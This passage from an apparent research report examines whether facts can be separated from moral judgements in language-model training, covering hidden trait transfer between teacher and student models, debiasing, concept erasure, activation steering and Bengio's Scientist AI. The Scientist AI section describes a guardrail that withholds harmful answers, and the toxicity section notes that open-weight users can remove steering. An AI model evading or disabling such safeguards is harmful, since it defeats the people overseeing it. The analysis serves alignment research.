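This evidence is strong for the models Nief and colleagues could examine. They couldn't check OpenAI's models, on which Cloud and colleagues had found the most consistent transfer, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may therefore be slightly overstated.

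Even if the transfer turned out to be robust, it would be little evidence about text written by people, because the teacher and student are copies of the same model. According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the signal lies in the few digits where the teacher's output differs from what the student would have produced, and the transfer stops if the student doesn't train on those digits. Training the student to match the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher's other tendencies, because the two share their weights. A human author isn't a modified copy of the model that trains on her text, so if a tide table she wrote passed on her love of cats, it would have to do so in some other way.

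The experiment matters more for corpora that language models have written or rewritten. Graham and colleagues had Claude write the training data for GPT-4.1 partly to avoid this kind of transfer, which researchers associate with training a model on text that the same model wrote. If a developer used one model to rewrite a corpus in neutral words and then trained a closely related model on the result, checking the words might not be enough to rule out this transfer.

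### "Is the dog large?" and "Is the dog allowed?"

If a developer did manage to train a system on facts alone, without any slant, someone might hope to add norms afterwards as explicit rules. The system would find the facts, and the rules would determine what follows from them.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this division of labour on people. They invented four simple codes, each prohibiting three features: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, the rule about dogs prohibited those that were large, badly groomed or aggressive.

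One group of participants saw pictures of dogs and, without seeing the rule, said whether each of three features was present. If a participant said that any of the features was present, the researchers counted the dog as breaking the rule. Another group read the rule and said whether each dog broke it. The researchers did the same with clothes, meals and comments, using 2,000 items for each code. 20 people in each group labelled every item.

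Logically the two methods should agree, since the rule prohibits those features and nothing else. But people reported the features more often than they reported violations. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The gap was largest for contested cases. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the first group disagreed with the rest of that group.

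Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that the first group lacked context, since a skirt can be short for an office but not for a party. So they told a third group about the setting but not the rule, and a significant difference remained. Changing whether people judged the violation before or after naming the features had no significant effect, nor did asking about complying with the rule instead of breaking it.

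The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer might hurt someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but saying it breaks the rule might make someone lose a home or a pet. This is the reasoning behind inductive risk. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should say "large". If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, she should be at least 67% sure before saying the dog breaks the rule. So she can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradicting herself.

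The experiment supports the distinction between facts and norms, at least as a description of how people think. If "the dog is large" and "the dog breaks the rule against large dogs" were the same judgement in different words, changing the question shouldn't have shifted the answers so consistently in one direction. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because "large" and "high in sugar" are vague. People may adjust what they count as large to suit the purpose of the question, and the second group was also less likely to say the features were present. The gap might well be smaller for more precise words like "colostrum" or "triangle".

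The same result counts against learning norms from factual labels. The researchers trained small image and text classifiers on each group's answers, then tested how well the classifiers predicted the second group's judgements of new items. In all four settings, the classifiers trained on factual labels found too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half of the training data.

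The participants were all online workers from one website. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct, and a landlord might prefer the stricter one. But neutral descriptions and the text of a rule are not enough to teach a machine to apply the rule as people would. The machine also needs examples of people deciding whether someone has broken a rule, and those examples are normative content.

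## Can judgements be removed from what a model has learned?

A developer could train a model on everything, including editorials and etiquette manuals, and then edit it to remove the judgements. The model would keep the evidence about people that is lost when the corpus is rewritten in neutral terms, and nobody would have to sort trillions of tokens. This works only if the model stores judgements separately enough from facts that the developer can remove the judgements and leave the facts.

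A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. Moving a point in one direction can make its meaning more feminine, for example, and moving it in another can make it more like a description of something bad. Someone who knew the direction for a judgement could try to delete that direction. Researchers first tried this about ten years ago, on a simpler technology.

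### Flowers, insects and job statistics

Programs of the 2010s often represented each word by a fixed list of about 300 numbers, called a word vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that word vectors trained on web text reproduce many associations that psychologists had found in people. Their preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), explains the method. To score a word such as "daffodil", they took its average cosine similarity to 25 pleasant words, such as "sunrise",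 and subtracted its average similarity to 25 unpleasant ones, such as "filth". They then compared the average score of 25 flowers with that of 25 insects and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores, which gives a result no greater than 2.

| Association | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.53 |
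| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.41 |
| Men's names closer to career words, women's names to family words | 1.81 |

They used nearly the same arithmetic to score 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with American labour statistics on the percentage of women in each occupation.

So one method recovers a harmless preference for flowers, a prejudice about names and a fact about who works as a plumber, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the three. In the preprint's words, "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A program that ranks job applicants shouldn't use the fact that most nurses are women, but a historian estimating from old advertisements how many women worked in a trade would need that kind of information.

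Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore preferred to leave the vectors alone and control what a system does with them, just as people can behave fairly despite their associations. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan similarly suggests treating biases as part of the language and deciding explicitly which ones are acceptable. In this report's terms, he would let the system represent a prejudice but not adopt it.

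### Subtracting a direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove the associations from the vectors themselves. They used vectors trained on Google News and worked in three steps:

1. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the single direction that best summarised the ten differences. Call it g, with length 1.
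2. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part that lies along g. The new vector is w − (w·g)g, which they rescaled to length 1.
3. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally far from both.

Before the change, the vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and afterwards with "physician". Ten people recruited online judged the 150 strongest analogies of this kind, and the share that most of the judges found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on three standard tests of word vectors hardly changed.

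The second step depends on a judgement about which words ought to be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 words that are gendered by definition and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They concede that the choice is partly subjective. "Rabbi" is a doubtful case because some Jewish congregations have female rabbis and others don't.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remains after the subtraction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort the edited vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier, which could draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original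 gender of 88.9% of the test words, down from 98.3% before the edit. For vectors made by a different method, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, the figure was higher, at 96.5%.

The edit fails because it changes only one direction out of 300. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have all lost the same component. Gonen and Goldberg explain that the gender direction measures a word's associations but doesn't determine them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Their edit moved "receptionist" down the list of softball-like occupations, but they had no reliable way to measure how much of this indirect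 bias remained.

### What an eraser can guarantee

Concept erasure means changing a model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers, so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for when an edit prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability for each class.

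The theorem says that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average point. It applies to convex penalties, whose curves bend upwards, such as the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. One half of the proof is short:

- With a convex penalty, replacing every score in a class by the class's average score can only lower the average penalty or leave it unchanged.
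- Because the classifier is linear, a class's average score is the score of its average point.
- If all classes have the same average point, they all get the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The original classifier therefore did no better than that guess.

In the other direction, if the average points differ, tilting a constant guess slightly along the difference lowers the logarithmic penalty.

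A small example shows both the strength and the weakness of this guarantee. Suppose class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class B consists of (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The first number identifies the class. The class averages, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ only in that number, so an editor deletes it. Class A is now 1 and −1, class B is 2 and −2, and both average 0.

Always guessing 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and no linear classifier does better. A linear classifier that gives B a higher probability for larger numbers will do well on 2 but badly on −2. If it uses the number itself as the log-odds of B, for example, its average penalty is 0.97. Yet ignoring the minus signs separates the classes perfectly, because A's numbers have size 1 and B's have size 2.

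The guarantee also doesn't stop every linear classifier from beating a guess. The rule "B if the number is above 1.5, otherwise A" is linear and gets three of the four points right. This is possible because the guarantee covers only convex penalties, and counting mistakes isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking. If class A is 0, 0 and 3 and class B is 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, but a random member of B is larger than a random member of A two times out of three.

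Language models are not linear, so they can use what a linear classifier misses. A common kind of artificial neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If one such neuron receives the number and another receives its negative, their outputs add up to the number's size, which reveals the class. To counter this, *LEACE* proposes erasing the concept again at every layer of the network, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept in ways no linear classifier can detect.

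No comparable guarantee covers every kind of classifier. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all of them without ruining the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an editor would be unable to find and remove it.

### When a fact goes with the verdict

Erasing a concept also damages any fact that correlates with it. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each of four prison governors. The first is 1 if writers condemned him and −1 if they praised him. The second is the number of deaths per hundred prisoners.

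| Verdict | Deaths per hundred | Second number after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned | 9 | 6 |
| Condemned | 7 | 4 |
| Praised | 3 | 6 |
| Praised | 1 | 4 |

Deleting the verdict isn't enough, because the condemned governors average 8 deaths and the praised ones 2, so a linear classifier could still predict the verdict from the deaths. The method in *LEACE* makes the smallest linear edit that equalises the averages. Here it sets the first number to zero, subtracts 3 from the deaths of condemned governors and adds 3 to those of praised ones, so both groups average 5. But the governor with 9 deaths is now identical to the one with 3, and the governor with 7 appears to have had fewer deaths than the one with 3.

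When the representation has only two numbers, every linear edit that hides the verdict loses the same information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, which hides a concept while preserving the representation's covariance with a fact the developer names. In this example, SPLINCE could only widen the gap between the 6s and the 4s. A real model has thousands of numbers and may also store the deaths in other ways, so it would probably lose less information.

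In real models, the measured losses range from slight to severe. In one test, *LEACE* erased gender from the numbers that BERT produced for short biographies, then had a classifier guess each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers trained the classifier afresh on the edited numbers, the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure had made the numbers' overall averages equal for men and women, but that doesn't guarantee equal averages among nurses or among surgeons.

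In another test, they removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights. The model's average penalty rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A program that uses only word frequencies scores 2.90, so the edit destroyed nearly half of the model's advantage over word-counting. Hardly any sentence is predictable without grammar, so removing a moral judgement should raise the penalty much less, though how much less depends on how many facts are removed with it.

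Perfect concept erasure would also be wrong for Bengio's and Russell's plans, which need a model that represents judgements without adopting them. Erasure removes the representation, so the model couldn't predict that a town would condemn its governor.

### Could a program find the judgements without labels?

All these methods need somebody to label the data, for example by specifying which words are female or which governors writers condemned. Nobody can label a whole corpus by hand, so it would help if a program could separate facts from judgements by itself.

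Researchers call a representation disentangled if each underlying factor has its own number, so that a change in one factor changes only that number. The factors are latent variables, which nobody observes directly and researchers have to infer from the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a model can't learn such a representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

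A simple case shows why. Suppose each report of a riot depends on two latent variables: v, how violent the crowd was, and d, how much the writer disapproves of crowds. Suppose also that they are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two new variables:

p = (v + d)/√2 and q = (v − d)/√2

Like v and d, p and q are independent and have the same bell curves. They also contain the same information, since adding p and q and dividing by √2 gives back v. A program that explains the reports by p and q will therefore assign every possible report the same probability as one that uses v and d. But p mixes the crowd's violence with the writer's disapproval. A million more reports wouldn't help to choose between the two explanations, so the fact and the judgement are not identifiable, meaning that the data can't determine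 them.

The theorem extends this beyond bell curves. Any two or more independent latent variables with a smooth enough distribution can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. Locatello and colleagues proved this only for independent variables, though they expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. Facts and judgements are rarely independent; for example, violent crowds attract more disapproval than peaceful ones.

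Despite this result, the task may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a good assumption could exploit. The researchers tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors, such as an object's shape and position, were known. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. These were small image models, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large language model might happen to learn.

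Several assumptions could take the place of full labels for "fact" and "judgement", but each has a cost:

- People could mark the verdicts in a sample of passages. The program would then learn those people's idea of a verdict, which other readers may not share.
- The developer could collect pairs of reports on the same event from opposite sides and assume that whatever both contain is fact. A dispute over whether the crowd at Peterloo was armed would then count as a difference in judgement, while the two sides' shared view that women shouldn't vote would count as a fact.
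- The developer could count as fact only what an instrument could have recorded. This works for deaths and dates but gives no label for why a town turned against its governor.

In each case the developer supplies the line between fact and judgement, and the program extends it to new text.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to suppress

Editing a model and filtering its corpus can work against each other. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in amounts ranging from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained two copies on each mixture.

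They then tried to suppress toxic output with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal numbers while it writes, without changing its weights. They found the 30 parts of the network that best distinguished toxic from harmless text and pushed them towards "harmless" with varying strength. An automatic rater scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts for toxicity, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the models' average penalty on ordinary web text (lower is better).

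| Share of 4chan posts | Steering | Toxicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering, and it also predicted text better. Strong steering nearly eliminated its toxicity but made it much worse at predicting text. Its loss was 3.23, compared with 2.60 for the clean, unsteered model, which means it typically gave the right next token only about half as much probability.

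Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some have to share directions. If toxic text is rare, toxicity may share a direction with something common and useful, and pushing against toxicity then damages the useful concept too. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, they found that a rare feature overlapped less with the others as they added more examples of it. When they trained Olmo-1B with 25% 4chan posts, simple classifiers detected toxicity in the model about one percentage point more accurately on average. That gain is small, but the number of parts that detected toxicity very well also grew, and the steering acts on those parts.

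The 10% model also ended up less toxic than the clean model after a common form of fine-tuning on preferred answers, scoring 27.45 against 38.86. After fine-tuning on example answers, the two scored nearly the same, at 37.62 and 39.27. Beyond 10%, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean one.

This counts against filtering out toxic text, at least for a developer who plans to correct the model later. It also fits Tice and colleagues' surprising result that a model trained on stories of badly behaved AIs did better after fine-tuning than one trained on the ordinary corpus. But anyone who can download the weights can switch off the steering, which would leave them with a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. Toxicity is also easy to isolate because abuse has a recognisable vocabulary, unlike a choice of true facts that favours one side.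 Adding more slanted reports might therefore not give the slant its own direction inside the model.

### Steering values in newer models

Evaluation is a large part of how a language model represents the meanings of words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared the vectors of 301 words in Google's Gemma 3 with Americans' ratings of the same words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. In both, good–bad was the scale most closely tied to the main axis of variation. When they shifted the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated the word as kinder. Across all the scales, shifting a word along one scale changed its rating on another in proportion to how closely the two scales' directions aligned.

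Other researchers had proposed a way to force the directions apart. It reduced the side effects, but Kozlowski and colleagues found that it also lowered the vectors' average correlation with people's ratings by about 20%. The overlap between "soft" and "kind" is part of what English speakers mean by those words, so removing it makes the model worse at understanding them. If McDowell is right about thick terms, we should expect some loss of this kind, though these correlations can't settle whether "cruel" has a neutral counterpart.

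Values are also connected. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tested steering on 20 human values from a psychological theory that predicts which values go together and which conflict. With one type of method, strengthening a value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Another type steered about as well but showed little of this pattern. Suppressing one value with the first type would therefore change several others, though fairly predictably.

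Most of these studies use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure how much knowledge a model loses. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along moral directions lowered none of the 11 models' scores by more than 2.25 percentage points, within the range of strengths used in the main experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method of steering for honesty or compassion kept scores within about 3 points of the original. Another method, which intervenes when text seems to fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, lowered a 70-billion-weight Llama model's score by 16 points. Neutral text also fell on that side, so the method kept correcting answers that had nothing wrong with them.

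In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested more directly whether moral judgement can be removed while facts remain. They wrote sentences that mention a cheap or expensive object alongside a good or bad deed, such as a Casio watch on a nurse's wrist while the speaker donates a kidney. They then asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, to rate the object's economic value. Although the deeds have no bearing on the objects' prices, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the deeds. The model also gave a low grammar rating to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children. Newer commercial models made this kind of grammar mistake rarely or not at all, though several still confused price with morality.

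The researchers found the moral direction, m, by subtracting the average internal numbers for 48 descriptions of bad deeds from the average for 48 descriptions of good ones. The usual edit, x − (x·m)m, removes the part of x that lies along m. This didn't work reliably, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses that part instead of removing it.

| Qwen2.5's ratings | Correlation before | Correlation at the strongest effect |
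|---|---|---|
| Morality, against people's ratings | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Economic value, against real prices | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Ratings of grammar also became more accurate. Ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of American states and the wetness of weather didn't change. So the edit weakened a moral judgement without making these ratings worse, and it improved the model's estimates of price, which that judgement had been distorting. This result is better than the example of the prison governors would suggest.

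The edit was far from complete, however. With a correlation of 0.68, the model still largely agreed with people about which deeds were worse. Cho and colleagues don't recommend suppressing morality, because it could do harm elsewhere. Their control questions also didn't depend on moral judgement, so the model could still answer a question about an elephant's size even if the edit had destroyed its knowledge of why people resent a cruel governor.

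## Can judgements be kept as facts about who said what?

Suppose a radical newspaper wrote in 1819 that the Manchester magistrates had acted wrongly. A loyalist would reject the judgement but could agree that the newspaper had printed it. A developer who records every judgement as something a particular person said doesn't need to delete any. These records would help a model predict that a town would condemn its governor, whereas concept erasure could leave it unable to. Weber similarly asked social scientists to treat norms as facts about what people hold.

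Bengio's Scientist AI depends on records of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. It sets out requirements and proves theorems about systems that meet them, but doesn't report a trained system.

### From a sentence to a probability

The design has four steps:

1. A program turns each source into records. Most are communication acts, which state that someone said something and give the author, the place of publication and the date. The program reserves a separate factual form for measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements. When in doubt, it has to record a communication act.
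2. Developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely one statement is to be true given others. It explains the records by latent variables, which are also sentences in the factual form. Whenever a record states that somebody asserted x, the latent variables must include "x is true".
3. A user asks a question in either form. For "the crowd was armed", the Predictor gives the probability that it was armed. For "a loyalist newspaper wrote that the crowd was armed", it gives the probability of such a report.
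4. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail program uses the Predictor to estimate whether the release would make some specified harm more likely. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer.

For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because the website did state this. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, and the Predictor should give it a very low probability because it conflicts with so much else. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this needn't change even if many people repeat the claim, since a better explanation is that they repeat it because they belong to a group with false beliefs.

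Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone would reach by starting from a prior and updating it correctly on every record. Bengio and his co-authors suggest a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions. Nobody could calculate the exact posterior for so many statements, so the Predictor approximates it.

A user can ask an ordinary language model what happened at Peterloo, but the model learned to answer by predicting what people write. The Scientist AI would treat what happened and what people write about it as separate questions from the start of training. It could still imitate a loyalist if asked what one would write, so it would represent the loyalist's view. The factual form of the question is meant to get an answer that doesn't depend on any writer's view.

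The training also must not reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that such training produces a dangerous Predictor. They reason that a difficult harmful plan needs many wrong safety estimates that fit together. In one illustration, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 turns of conversation with each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but they concede that nobody can directly compute the two quantities that determine the bound.

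The researchers also require that the prior and the dataset be chosen only to find out what is true, not to steer what people do. This rules out picking records to favour a policy, but the written record would still have its ordinary slant. Because a report is itself an event with causes, the system could learn that people write about murders but seldom about breathing. But the researchers' causal models don't explain how records are chosen for the dataset, so the system probably couldn't correct for a quality filter that had removed rural newspapers.

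### Who sorts the records?

Bengio and his co-authors specify what the labelling program must achieve but give no complete algorithm. Thermometer readings and tweets are easy to label, but other cases are harder. Bengio and his co-authors count observations from medical studies as scientific data, which can enter the corpus in the factual form. In the dioxin study that Douglas discusses, pathologists had to vote on which growths were cancers. If the program records the resulting count as a measurement, a judgement about borderline growths enters the corpus as a fact. The program could instead record how each pathologist classified each growth, but it would then need to detect that counting tumours involves such judgements. An unemployment rate raises the same difficulty.

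Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested building a rough first version by using existing language models to label who said what and to list verified facts, starting with statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. But wide agreement is a weaker standard than measurement or proof. In 1819, a labeller who applied it to published writing might have accepted as fact the claim that women were unfit to vote.

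The full design can't start from an ordinary pretrained language model, because the design's guarantees depend on training on labelled records. But if a language model labels the records, that model's slant can still enter through the labels.

### One report of a riot

A small example shows what the records add. Suppose that 30% of protests in some country are violent, and that half of the newspapers are hostile to protesters and half are sympathetic. They use the word "riot" at these rates:

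| Newspaper | Writes "riot" if the protest was violent | Writes "riot" if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sympathetic | 0.4 | 0.02 |

A reader sees the word "riot" in a report of one protest and wants to know whether it was violent. If he doesn't know which kind of newspaper it came from, he has to average the rates. The chance of the word is then 0.65 for a violent protest and 0.21 for a peaceful one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of violence is

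(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.21) = 0.195 / 0.342, or about 0.57.

If he knows the newspaper is hostile, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.55, or about 0.49. If it is sympathetic, the result is 0.12 / 0.134, or about 0.90. The word is much stronger evidence in a sympathetic newspaper because such a newspaper hardly ever uses it for a peaceful protest. The reader never has to decide whether "riot" was a fair word.

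A reader who saw only the word "riot" could also make a fair guess at the source, because 80% of the reports containing it come from hostile newspapers. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model about writers in this way, but a guess isn't as good as a label. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove that no way of processing an utterance can recover its intended meaning beyond a limit set by the ambiguity of its words. Knowing the context, such as who is speaking, removes part of that ambiguity. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and his coworkers understand that he wants them to bring one. A long article contains more clues to its context than a shout does, so labels probably help most with short or anonymous texts.

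Labels also matter when reports are not independent. If ten hostile newspapers each sent a reporter and all ten wrote "riot", the probability of violence would be above 0.999. If nine of them had copied the tenth, it would still be 0.49. The words are the same in both cases, so the records also need to show where each newspaper got its story.

### When nobody knows the newspapers' habits

The example assumed the newspapers' rates were known. A real system would have to use the same reports to work out both how violent the protests were and how slanted the newspapers are.

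Suppose two newspapers, the Herald and the Star, cover thousands of the same protests. A system can count how often both write "riot", how often only the Herald does, how often only the Star does, and how often neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so they supply three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of protests that were violent, and two rates for each newspaper. Here are two explanations of the same reports:

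| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Protests that were violent | 30% | 50% |
| Herald writes "riot" if violent | 90% | 85% |
| Herald writes "riot" if peaceful | 40% | 25% |
| Star writes "riot" if violent | 40% | 26.7% |
| Star writes "riot" if peaceful | 2% | 0.1% |

Under either explanation, both newspapers write "riot" for 11.36% of protests, only the Herald does for 43.64%, only the Star does for 2.04%, and neither does for 42.96%. But in explanation B the protesters are more violent and the Herald is less prejudiced. The percentages are the same either way, so no number of reports from these two newspapers is enough to work out how violent the protesters were or how slanted the coverage was.

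A third newspaper adds two unknowns, making seven, and raises the number of independent shares to seven as well. Having as many shares as unknowns doesn't guarantee that we can work out the unknowns. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a model with 14 unknowns and 15 independent shares that still has infinitely many solutions. But the paper builds on a theorem by Kruskal which implies that three newspapers are generally enough here, provided that their errors are independent once we know whether a protest was violent.

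The algebra shows why. Call the share of violent protests p. For each newspaper, take the difference between its two rates, and call the three differences a, b and c. The covariance of two newspapers measures how much more often they both write "riot" than they would by chance:

- For the first two newspapers, it is C₁₂ = p(1 − p)ab.
- The other pairs give C₁₃ = p(1 − p)ac and C₂₃ = p(1 − p)bc.
- The corresponding figure for all three at once is T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)abc.

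With only the Herald and the Star, C₁₂ is 0.0399, and many combinations of p, a and b produce that number. With a third newspaper, the system can calculate

T² / (C₁₂ × C₁₃ × C₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

The newspapers' rates have cancelled out, leaving only the share of violent protests. The result is about 0.76 if 30% of protests were violent and 0 if half were, so the third newspaper can rule out one of the two explanations. (The calculation fails if any newspaper uses "riot" equally often for violent and peaceful protests, because the bottom of the fraction is then zero.)

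The result is also 0.76 if the labels are swapped, so that 70% of protests were violent and the Herald writes "riot" for 40% of violent protests and 90% of peaceful ones. The reports divide the protests into two groups, but the counts don't determine which group to call violent. Allman and her co-authors say that statisticians can usually accept such swaps. Someone who wants to know what happened needs an outside measurement, such as hospital records of injuries at some of the protests.

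Bengio and colleagues expect most of this anchoring to come from language. People also paraphrase, translate and deny the statement "the protest was violent", and report it alongside measurements, so a system that gave it the wrong meaning should explain all this material badly. That is plausible for violence, which people mention together with broken windows and broken bones, but less reassuring for words that don't relate to any measurement.

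### A slant that every source shares

Now suppose that all three newspapers write "riot" whenever a crowd carries banners, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and that crowds carry banners at 60% of protests. The newspapers always agree, so the best explanation appears to be that 60% of protests were violent and no newspaper ever made a mistake. Ten more newspapers with the same habit would make the system more confident in that explanation. The slant looks like a fact about the protests, and only something like the injury records could expose it.

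Bengio and his co-authors assume that facts will usually explain what people say better than a separate explanation for each speaker, because one fact can account for many reports. For example, a chemical being poisonous would explain warnings about it in several languages. But one widespread prejudice can also account for many reports. The claim that women were unfit to vote would explain many newspaper articles from 1819, but so would the claim that nearly all the writers believed it. Evidence about women's knowledge of politics might count against the first explanation, but no instrument can measure whether women ought to vote.

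The safety theorem doesn't cover this problem because it measures danger by the ideal posterior for the same records. If the records share a slant that nothing in them reveals, the ideal posterior has it too. The researchers acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

### What did the official want?

A system that explains people also has to infer their goals. Russell expected that a machine observing an official who took bribes would learn that he wanted an education for his children. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone can't establish a person's goals.

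They describe a person by a hidden reward function R, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a hidden planner p, which turns goals into conduct and includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness. Only the resulting conduct, π = p(R), is visible. They prove that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that conduct.

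Three absurd explanations therefore fit everything the official does:

- He has no goals and acts from fixed habits.
- He values each thing he does for its own sake and always chooses perfectly.
- He hates everything he does and unfailingly picks the worst option.

Watching him for longer wouldn't separate his goals from the way he pursues them, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. This differs from the newspaper example, where a third independent source could separate fact from slant.

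Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here either. Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the official's conduct, and each absurd explanation needs hardly any more. Reversing both his goals and his planner also adds almost no information, so we can't use simplicity to tell what he wants from its opposite.

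A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour probably takes longer to describe, because human bias is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include many such details. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

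This matters for the Scientist AI because Bengio and his co-authors suggest a simplicity prior. They class intentions as unobservable, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that communication acts are usually all we have to go on about what people actually want. The prior might then lead the system to assign similar probabilities to several accounts of what the official wanted, or a high probability to an absurd one.

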